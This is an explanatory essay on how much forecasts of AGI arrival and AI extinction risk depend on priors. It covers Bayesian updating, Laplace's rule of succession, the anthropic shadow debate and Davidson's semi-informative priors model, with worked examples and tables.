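# How much AI timeline and risk forecasts depend on their priors

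## What a prior does in a forecast, and when evidence fails to move it

Forecasts about advanced AI mostly estimate when machines will match human ability and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Neither event has happened yet, so forecasters combine measurements, such as the growth of computing power, with assumptions they held before they saw the data. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards.

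Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Forecasters often ask about something narrower than these terms, and the wording greatly affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two descriptions sound nearly the same.

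Published forecasts for AGI range from next year to the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected it in 2050 if that happens. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%, because the date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on shorter-range questions, said 2047. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, using a definition that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet.

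The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the near end of the range of forecasts. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, looked at the same evidence and put the probability of that 2027 arrival at somewhat under 50%.

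Risk forecasts differ by even larger ratios. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that in a 2022 tournament AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Those two forecasts predate ChatGPT and cover a much longer period than Hubinger's.

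Definitions and dates explain only some of the disagreement among forecasts. Probability theory allows people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, to reach very different conclusions, and Sarma and colleagues observe that this often happens.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In odds form, Bayes' rule for updating on evidence is a single multiplication:

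$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here *H* is the hypothesis and *E* is the evidence. The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, and the next is the prior odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

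Anna and Ben are two hypothetical forecasters. Anna gives a 20% chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, and Ben gives 0.1%. Both then see a finding that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Anna's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. Ben's go from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%.

Ben updated on the finding as much as Anna did, since both multiplied their odds by ten. Her odds are still 250 times his, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 to 70 percentage points. Moving Ben from his prior to Anna's current probability would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,500.

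More evidence brings their percentages together, but slowly. Suppose they see three such findings in all, each still ten times as likely under the danger hypothesis given the others. Anna is now at 99.6% and Ben at 50%. After six findings, both are above 99.8%. Pruss (2012) remarks that priors wash out only to the extent that people have already converged on 0 or 1. Most AI forecasters are in the middle of the scale, where differences in priors still noticeably affect the forecasts.

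### Why a forecast stays put

A forecast may barely change after new evidence because its prior is very firm, because everyone already expected the evidence, or because the model behind the forecast doesn't take that evidence into account. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell which of these reasons applies.

A prior can resist evidence because it is extreme or because it is heavy. Ben's prior is extreme. The limiting case is a prior of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A heavy prior is equivalent to having already seen a lot of evidence, so two people can publish the same probability and differ greatly in how far new evidence moves them. Suppose one sceptic about a coin has an opinion equivalent to having seen one head and eight tails, and a second has an opinion equivalent to ten heads and eighty tails. Both expect heads with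 probability 11%. If 13 of the next 20 flips come up heads, the first sceptic moves to 48% and the second only to 21%.

Evidence that both sides of a disagreement expected has a likelihood ratio near one, so it barely changes either side's forecast, however open-minded they are. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. It also asked what length of task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, and all three medians fell between three and four hours. A result in that range would be weak evidence about whether 2028 or 2037 is closer to correct.

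Extinction forecasts have the same problem on a larger scale. According to 80,000 Hours, the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament both put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%. If it arrives, and if nothing less powerful could have caused the extinction they had in mind, the experts' estimate rises from 3% to 3.3% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.42%. The arrival of powerful AI would therefore leave their disagreement almost unchanged.

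Evidence can move a forecast a lot when the forecast had rated it unlikely. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded, from an estimate by the research organisation METR, that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. The odds of any rival hypothesis that had given it a 50% chance would rise more than twelvefold relative to such a forecast. The whole team moved its dates earlier.

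A formal model's forecast can also stay the same because new evidence doesn't correspond to any of the model's inputs. The AI Futures Project's model estimates when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model originally based this estimate on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The model could not use programmers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, or the revenue of AI companies, until the team built methods for including both. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes these methods.

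Forecasters can account for such evidence by changing a number that they set by judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut may have been right, but no formula connects its size to his impression.

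On a ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, 74% of the Forecasting Research Institute's returning panelists gave a forecast within one point of the one they had given nine months earlier. We can't tell whether this was stubbornness without knowing what they had expected to see in those nine months.

### When differing priors wash out

A standard reply to worries about priors is that people who start far apart will come to agree if they share enough evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a precise version of this in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* works through it. Two people assign different probabilities to some process and then watch the same data indefinitely. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, both can be certain that their predictions about the whole future will converge. If Anna allows for everything Ben thinks possible but Ben doesn't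 do the same for her, only Ben can be certain of this. If each has ruled out everything the other thinks possible, their predictions may stay as far apart as possible, however long they watch.

QuantEcon illustrates convergence with a simulated coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Two observers watch the same flips, one initially giving heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differ by only about 0.01. But even in this setting, which favors convergence, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event over the entire future shrinks more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23.

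AGI forecasters have no evidence comparable to the 600 flips. AGI arrives once or not at all, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Years in which nothing happens are also weak evidence. If we take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10%, someone who accepts it gives ten years without extinction a probability of 90%, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible gives them close to 100%. After ten such years, someone who began evenly split between the two views would still give the 10% view a probability of 47%.

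Some evidence arrives regularly, such as test scores and time horizons. With enough test scores, forecasters' predictions of future scores will converge. Their AGI dates will converge only if they also agree on what a score implies about AGI, and they often disagree about that.

### Sensitivity analysis

When more data won't settle a question soon, forecasters can still use sensitivity analysis to find out how much the answer depends on their assumptions. They change a model's inputs and see how much its output changes. A simple trend forecast is enough to show the main kinds of sensitivity analysis.

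According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median values, before he revised them, were that an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years, about 6,000 hours, and that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months. With those values, getting from 1.5 to 6,000 hours takes twelve doublings, or 66 months.

| Assumptions | Months from April 2026 |
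|---|---|
| Three working years needed, doubling every 5.5 months | 66 |
| Doubling every 4 months instead | 48 |
| One working year needed instead | 57 |
| Both of those changes | 42 |
| Original inputs, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 39 |

Changing one input at a time shows that the doubling time matters most here, but this method can mislead about the combined effect. The two changes save 18 and 9 months separately but 24 together rather than 27, because removing a doubling saves less time when doublings are shorter. Modellers with many uncertain inputs therefore vary them all at once. They assign probabilities to a range of values for each input, draw thousands of combinations and look at the spread of results. That spread is only as trustworthy as the ranges and probabilities, which are usually judgements. Sarma and colleagues call the sensitivity of forecasts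 based on the human brain's computing power "extreme", since modest changes to one biological estimate can shift the date by decades.

Letting the doublings speed up changes the model's structure. In the table, this change has a larger effect than both input changes combined, and it makes the horizon infinite after 55 months. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that people disagree strongly about how much the real trend will steepen, and that the choice can produce "vastly different predictions". An analysis that varies every number but keeps the structure fixed will miss this effect completely.

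The best check is to run several model structures on the same evidence, as Lifland and colleagues did in November. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A simple extrapolation of AI staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

### When dependence on a prior is a fault

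Even a good forecast has a prior in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The rules of probability alone don't settle whether she should now be more confident that the next one will be black. Her confidence should rise under some consistent priors and fall under others.

Philosophers disagree about what else to require of a prior. Subjective Bayesians permit any consistent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased, which they usually take to mean spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) argues instead that a prior is good if a person who starts from it would have beliefs that converge on the truth as evidence comes in.

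A prior of zero on something that might be true fails that last test, because no evidence could ever correct it. Counting the same evidence twice is a fault by any standard. If Anna's 20% already reflects this year's advances in AI, she can't also apply a likelihood ratio for those advances. Probably the most common fault in this field is publishing one figure as if the data had produced it, when the answer varies widely across priors that the forecaster would admit are reasonable.

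Shendruk makes roughly this last criticism of p(doom), the AI industry's name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction. She complains that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. This seems fair when someone presents the number as a measurement. It is less fair to Hubinger, who presented his as a judgement by writing "I personally think". But he gave only the number, so a reader can't tell what probability he started from or what evidence has changed it since.

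## The rule of succession: estimating the chance of something that has never happened

AGI has never arrived and humans have never gone extinct, so estimating the probability of either event from its past frequency gives zero, which would rule it out. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth century, avoids this by combining the record of successes and failures with a prior. Because of the prior, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is above zero even when there have been no successes so far.

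### The sunrise problem

Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days. How confident should they be that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability *p* of rising every day, and that before any observations, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The second assumption is called the uniform prior, and it is the best-known ignorance prior (a prior meant to express no knowledge).

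For any particular *p*, the chance of *N* sunrises in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. Averaging over all the values of *p* gives the chance of seeing *N* sunrises, and the same average for *N* + 1 gives the chance of seeing one more as well. Dividing one by the other gives the chance of a sunrise tomorrow:

$$P(\text{sunrise tomorrow} \mid N \text{ sunrises}) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{N+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{N}\,dp} = \frac{1/(N+2)}{1/(N+1)} = \frac{N+1}{N+2}$$

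More generally, after *S* successes in *N* trials, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is equivalent to starting with two extra trials, known as virtual observations, of which one was a success and one a failure.

Laplace assumed that history began 5,000 years earlier and calculated the odds of another sunrise as 1,826,214 to one. Later writers ridiculed him for this figure, but he meant it for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises. As Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession*, Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

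### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI that costs no more than a human doing the same work. He started the count in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and treated each year since then as a failed trial. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gave a 1/66 chance that AGI would arrive in 2021.

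For longer periods there is a short formula. Under the uniform prior, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that another *m* years all fail, and the rest is the chance of at least one success:

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ years} \mid n \text{ failures}) = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

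With *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 16/81, or about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

At the end of 2026, assuming AGI in Davidson's sense doesn't yet exist, there are 70 failures and ten years left, so the chance is 10/81, or about 12%. Most of the fall from 20% comes from the shorter window. The rule gives 13.3% for the ten years after 2020 and 12.3% for the ten years after 2026, so six more failures lower the ten-year forecast by one percentage point.

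The forecast fell even though AI improved a lot in those six years, because its only input is whether AGI has arrived. Every year without AGI lowers the forecast, whatever else happened that year. Davidson lists this as one weakness of his approach. It leaves out evidence about how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching, which he acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people.

### What goes wrong

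The problem is clearest before there have been any failures, when the formula gives a chance of *m*/(*m* + 1) of success within *m* years. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. Davidson objects that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that a prior this optimistic in 1956 is still too optimistic after updating on the failures since.

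The early forecasts also depend on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade has five trials and a 5/6 chance of success. If a trial lasts a month, the decade has 120 trials and a 120/121 chance.

| Prior and length of trial | First ten years | 2021–2036, after 64 years of failure | 2027–2036, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, two years | 83% | 19.5% | 12.2% |
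| Uniform, one year | 91% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Uniform, one month | 99% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Jeffreys, one year | 82% | 10.5% | 6.4% |

By 2020 the length of the trial hardly affects the estimate, because the failures outweigh that part of the prior. The last row of the table shows that some of the prior still matters.

That row uses an alternative ignorance prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 1. It is equivalent to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, where the uniform prior has one of each. The first trial still has a 50% chance of success, but failures then lower the estimate faster because they are weighed against only half a virtual success. The forecast for 2036 is about half of Laplace's after either 64 or 70 years of failure.

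So two priors that are both meant to express ignorance give estimates that differ by a factor of two. The uniform prior follows the principle of indifference, which objective Bayesians use to spread probability evenly over the possibilities. But the possibilities can be listed in more than one way, and a spread that is even over one list may be uneven over another. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over the yearly chance of AGI, for example, is 71% confident that the two-year chance is above one half. Probabilities can also be expressed as odds, and whether a spread is even depends on which scale one uses, as noted in a discussion of *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* on the forum LessWrong. The Jeffreys prior is meant to come out the same on every scale.

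Joseph Bertrand's paradox is the classic geometrical example of the principle of indifference giving conflicting answers. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether the chord is picked by its endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint. Zabell concludes that the only satisfactory version of the principle is that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so, which would make an ignorance prior a judgement too.

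Treating the years as interchangeable is a further judgement. The rule fits a series of trials whose order makes no difference, like draws from an urn, but AI research in 1957 involved far fewer people and far less computing power than it does now. Davidson kept the rest of Laplace's set-up but counted each year of work by one researcher as a trial, and got 71% by 2036 instead of 20%. Counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial gave 14%. Switching between months and years made little difference to the later forecasts because both are fixed amounts of time, but switching from time to effort makes a large difference because effort grows.

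Finally, the uniform prior gives no probability to AGI never arriving. As *m* grows, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) approaches 1, however many failures came before. Zabell describes how critics criticized the rule for this for decades, since the same reasoning makes it certain that the sun will stop rising some day. In 1919 Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed reserving some probability for an event always happening and for it never happening.

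This repair drastically changes the AGI forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 had given a 10% probability to AGI being impossible and had spread the other 90% by Laplace's method. Seventy years without AGI are certain if it is impossible and have a probability of 1/71 otherwise. The probability that AGI is impossible would now be 89%, and the forecast for 2036 would drop from 12% to 1.4%. This isn't good evidence that AGI is impossible, because the uniform prior made an early success so likely that almost any rival hypothesis would gain a lot of probability after 70 years without one.

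### A version without trials

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), published by the research organisation Epoch, offers a solution to the dependence on trial length. It illustrates the problem with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and puts the same chance at 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer falls towards 1/2.

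They replace the chance per trial with a rate, λ, the average number of events per unit of time. Someone who knows nothing about the rate should get the same forecast whether they measure it per day or per century, and the only prior with this property is proportional to 1/λ. Its total is infinite, so it isn't a true probability distribution, but it becomes one after at least one event. If *S* events have happened in a period *T*, the chance that none happens in a further period *t* is

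$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}$$

If *S* is zero, this would imply that the event can never happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which gives the same answer as Laplace's rule with infinitely short trials. The chance of at least one event is then *t*/(*T* + *t*). For AGI that is 20% for the 16 years after 2020 and 12.5% for the ten years after 2026. The chance reaches 50% over a future period as long as the wait so far, which for AGI would end in 2096.

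The forecast no longer depends on the unit of time, but it still depends on the virtual success. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely and that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. The forecast for 2036 is 6.5% with half a virtual success and 23% with two, and we can't determine from seventy years of failure how many to assume.

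The forecaster still has to decide which year to start counting from. If serious attempts at AGI began only in 2000, the estimate rises from 12.5% to 28%. The rule is also unreliable when the record is short. One year into AI research, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI in the following ten years, which is no better than the estimate from Laplace's rule. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period to forecast.

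### Records without a catastrophe

The choice of start date matters even more for catastrophes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years without going extinct, so the time-invariant rule gives about a 0.05% chance of extinction in the next century. If we count only the 81 years of the nuclear age, the same rule gives 55%. Applied to the four years since ChatGPT's release, it gives a 71% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years.

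The two larger figures are not credible. A short record contains little evidence, so the one imaginary extinction that the rule adds largely determines the estimate. AGI forecasts made with the rule have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the record they use is longer than the ten years they forecast.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid the virtual success by asking a more modest question. They consider only natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and ask which extinction rates are hard to reconcile with the fact that humans are still here. At a constant rate μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

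$$P(\text{survival for } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\mu t}$$

If humanity's true extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, and at a negligible rate, survival would be nearly certain. Extending the record to two million years, back to the origin of the genus *Homo*, lowers the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival to 1 in 870,000 a year.

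These are likelihood ratios, so readers can multiply their own prior odds by them. Only someone who started out extremely confident in a high rate would still believe in it. The fossil evidence is also consistent with the bounds. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

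These bounds don't apply to new technology, because they cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and the risks from nuclear weapons and advanced AI are new. Some natural risks may also have changed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite the objection that the 1-in-870,000 figure leaves out how old threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They calculate that someone who puts the yearly risk from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by a factor of at least 14 to 870, depending on the bound.

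We can use their method to see how little a short record rules out. If the yearly rate of extinction is 2.3 divided by the length of the record in years, the chance of surviving the whole record is one in ten. Taking that rate as the upper limit, the 81 years of the nuclear age give a limit of 2.8% a year. A steady risk of 1% a year is well below this, yet it adds up to a 63% chance of extinction over a century. For the four years since ChatGPT, the limit is a rate of 0.58 a year, which means a 44% chance of extinction every year. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore compatible with nearly every published estimate of the risk.

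Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the risks humans create are probably larger than the natural ones. They point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. But Kennedy's odds were his impression and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, so neither comes from the record.

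### The objection that only survivors can look back

All of these calculations count survival as evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom object, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), that no observer could ever find that their own species had failed to survive. They argue in a companion note in *Nature* that if intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's long survival can't rule out even a universe in which the typical neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years, because the few observers in it would all live in places that had escaped by luck.

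*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the argument to disasters that people sometimes survive, and concluded that historical records systematically understate the danger. It used a simple model, an earlier version of which appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In each period, a disaster such as a supervolcanic eruption happens with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. In the main example, *P* is 1/2 and *Q* is 1/10. Among histories that end with someone alive to study them, eruptions have then occurred in only about one period in eleven, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate survivors observe.

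Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. Suppose that humanity has lived through *n* periods with *k* eruptions and survived them all. Each eruption that people survived contributes a factor of *PQ* to the probability of this history, and each quiet period contributes 1 − *P*:

$$(PQ)^k (1-P)^{n-k} = Q^k \times P^k (1-P)^{n-k}$$

The term for surviving the eruptions, *Q* to the power *k*, doesn't depend on *P*, so it doesn't affect the estimate of *P*. The rest of the formula is the same as for a coin that landed heads *k* times in *n* flips, so the best estimate of *P* is the observed frequency, *k*/*n*.

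The chance of surviving 22 periods is about 1 in 515,000 if *P* is 1/2 and 15% if *P* is 1/11, so survival alone favors the lower rate by a factor of 79,000. Given survival, a record of two eruptions favors the higher rate, but only by a factor of 15. The combined evidence favors the lower rate by about 5,000 to one. In Thomas's view, people who argue for an anthropic shadow give too much weight to the factor of 15 and neglect the factor of 79,000.

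Whether this settles the matter depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out centenarians on the diet, the fact that none of them died young tells her nothing about it. She learns a great deal if she instead picks young people on the diet at random and later finds that they all reached 100. Thomas thinks our position is closer to the second study, because a Martian historian who was never in danger would infer a low rate from the Earth's record, and humans have essentially the same evidence. He expects some philosophers to resist one step of this argument because they begin from a standpoint where people don't yet know who they are, and from there the number of observers in a world can affect the probabilities. Thomas prefers the ordinary rule that people should match their beliefs to known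 chances.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the bias. In the simplest of their four models, the ability to study the past arises by chance at a constant rate. Even if this usually takes far longer than 200,000 years, their bounds loosen by less than a factor of two. This is because when extinction rates are high, the few lineages that produce scientists must do so quickly, and those scientists would find a short history behind them. The bias becomes severe only if the ability takes a nearly fixed and very long time to develop, which they consider implausible. Thomas argues that even their small correction is a mistake, because it takes as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, when this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

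Whether survival counts as evidence about extinction risk matters little for recent technologies, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence at best. If it does count, the 81 years of the nuclear age should lower the odds of a 1% yearly extinction risk, relative to a negligible one, by a factor of about 2.3, and the four years since ChatGPT should lower them by a factor of only 1.04. Otherwise, the odds should not change.

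## Davidson's semi-informative priors and their four inputs

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, and this causes most of the rule's problems when it is applied to AGI. Davidson kept the rest of Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability. He built his model for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and whether AGI exists yet. He then asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

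He calls the answer a semi-informative prior because it draws on common sense and the history of other technologies, but not on what AI systems can do. His central estimate is about 8%, and other choices he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

### The formula

The first input is the start date, from which failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956. The second is the definition of a trial, which in the simplest version is a calendar year. The third is the first-trial probability, the chance that a trial succeeds before any failures have been observed. If we write it as 1/*N*, Davidson prefers *N* = 300 for calendar years, a value he chose by comparing AGI with four groups of other technologies and research problems. The fourth is the number of virtual successes, *v*. The larger *v* is, the less each new failure lowers the estimated chance of success.

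The last two inputs describe an imaginary record of *v* successes in *vN* trials. After *n* real failures the record has *v* successes in *vN* + *n* trials, so the expected chance of success on the next trial is

$$E(p) = \frac{v}{vN + n} = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v*, the number of virtual successes, is 1. Under this rule, 64 years of failure had cut the yearly chance of AGI from 1/2 to 1/66 by the end of 2020. With *N* = 300 and the same *v*, those 64 years cut the chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because the prior probability of early success was already low.

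With one virtual success there is again a short formula for the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials:

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ trials} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 this is 16/379, or 4.2%. The formula also makes the first-trial probability easier to interpret. Before any failures, the chance of success within *N* − 1 trials is exactly one half, so choosing 1/300 means assuming that, as of 1956, there was a 50% chance AGI would take more than 299 years.

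### Which inputs matter

| First-trial probability | Years of research for an even chance of AGI | Chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 199 | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 499 | 2.8% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 0.52% |

Davidson favours first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thinks values outside this table's range would be hard to justify. The forecast is almost proportional to the first-trial probability in the lower rows. In the upper rows, the past failures limit the forecast to at most Laplace's 20%, even if the first-trial probability is very high. He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is a poor reason for a forecast much below 5%. A forecast that low requires having expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

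The number of virtual successes has a smaller effect. Someone who initially gave AGI a yearly chance of 1/100 shouldn't be very surprised by 50 years without it. With a tenth of a virtual success, those 50 years would cut the chance to 1/600, which Davidson finds much too large a change. With ten virtual successes, 100 years of failure would lower it only to 1/110. He finds that change too small, since a steady chance of 1/100 would produce 100 straight failures only about 37% of the time. He therefore prefers a value between 0.5 and 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with half a virtual success, 4.2% with one and 5.1% with ten. At 1/100, where failures are more surprising, the same three values give 6.4%, 8.9% and 14%.

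The start date matters little for the same reason. At 1/300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%, though at 1/50 the forecast rises from 12% to 19%. One could also start at 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Because technology moved far more slowly in ancient times, Davidson weighted each year by an estimate of its technological progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then came to only 139 trials, and the forecast at 1/300 was 3.1%. If every year since 5000 BC counted equally, the forecast would be about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability.

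Past failures and initial pessimism are interchangeable in this model. Someone who starts counting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and sees 139 failures by 1956 then has the same beliefs as someone who starts in 1956 with 1/239. Both will also update identically on every later failure. So we can't tell from the final distribution how much of someone's pessimism came from evidence and how much they started with.

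### Counting effort instead of years

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the model, describes it as a sequence of Bernoulli trials (repeated yes-or-no experiments). Davidson counted trials in years and also in 1% increases in the total number of researcher-years so far. In the economic model he borrows, each such increase improves technology by a fixed percentage, and he assumes that each 1% improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

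He then chose the first-trial probability for this new kind of trial so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as before. For the typical rate he took 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half typical years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 years of new chances. With *N* = 300, the forecast rises from 4.2% to 7.9%.

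This depends on what growth rate counts as typical. If the typical field grows at 8.6%, at the high end of the fields in his data, the forecast is only 5.1%.

His third definition counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, in which an AI system learns from data, as a trial. To set the first-trial probability, he assumed that doubling the total researcher-years is equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He based this on one image-recognition test, where better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given score between five and six times while researcher-years roughly doubled.

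The largest training run as of 2020 was that of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and he considered budgets of $100 million and $100 billion for the largest run, which would buy about 2,000 times and 2 million times GPT-3's computation. The smaller budget gives a forecast of 7% and the larger one 13%. He averaged these with the results of other versions, which set the first-trial probability from the computation in a human lifetime or in evolution, and reached 15%.

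| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Switching from time to effort therefore raises the central forecast by a factor of two to four, because effort is growing unusually fast and many more trials fit into the next few years. Davidson acknowledges that the effort-based versions count the rapid inflow of researchers but ignore the evidence it provides that earlier research went well.

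### The hyperprior and the final 8%

Davidson gave each version of the model an initial weight to avoid relying on a single version. These weights form a hyperprior, a prior over priors. He then updated them according to how well each version predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2020.

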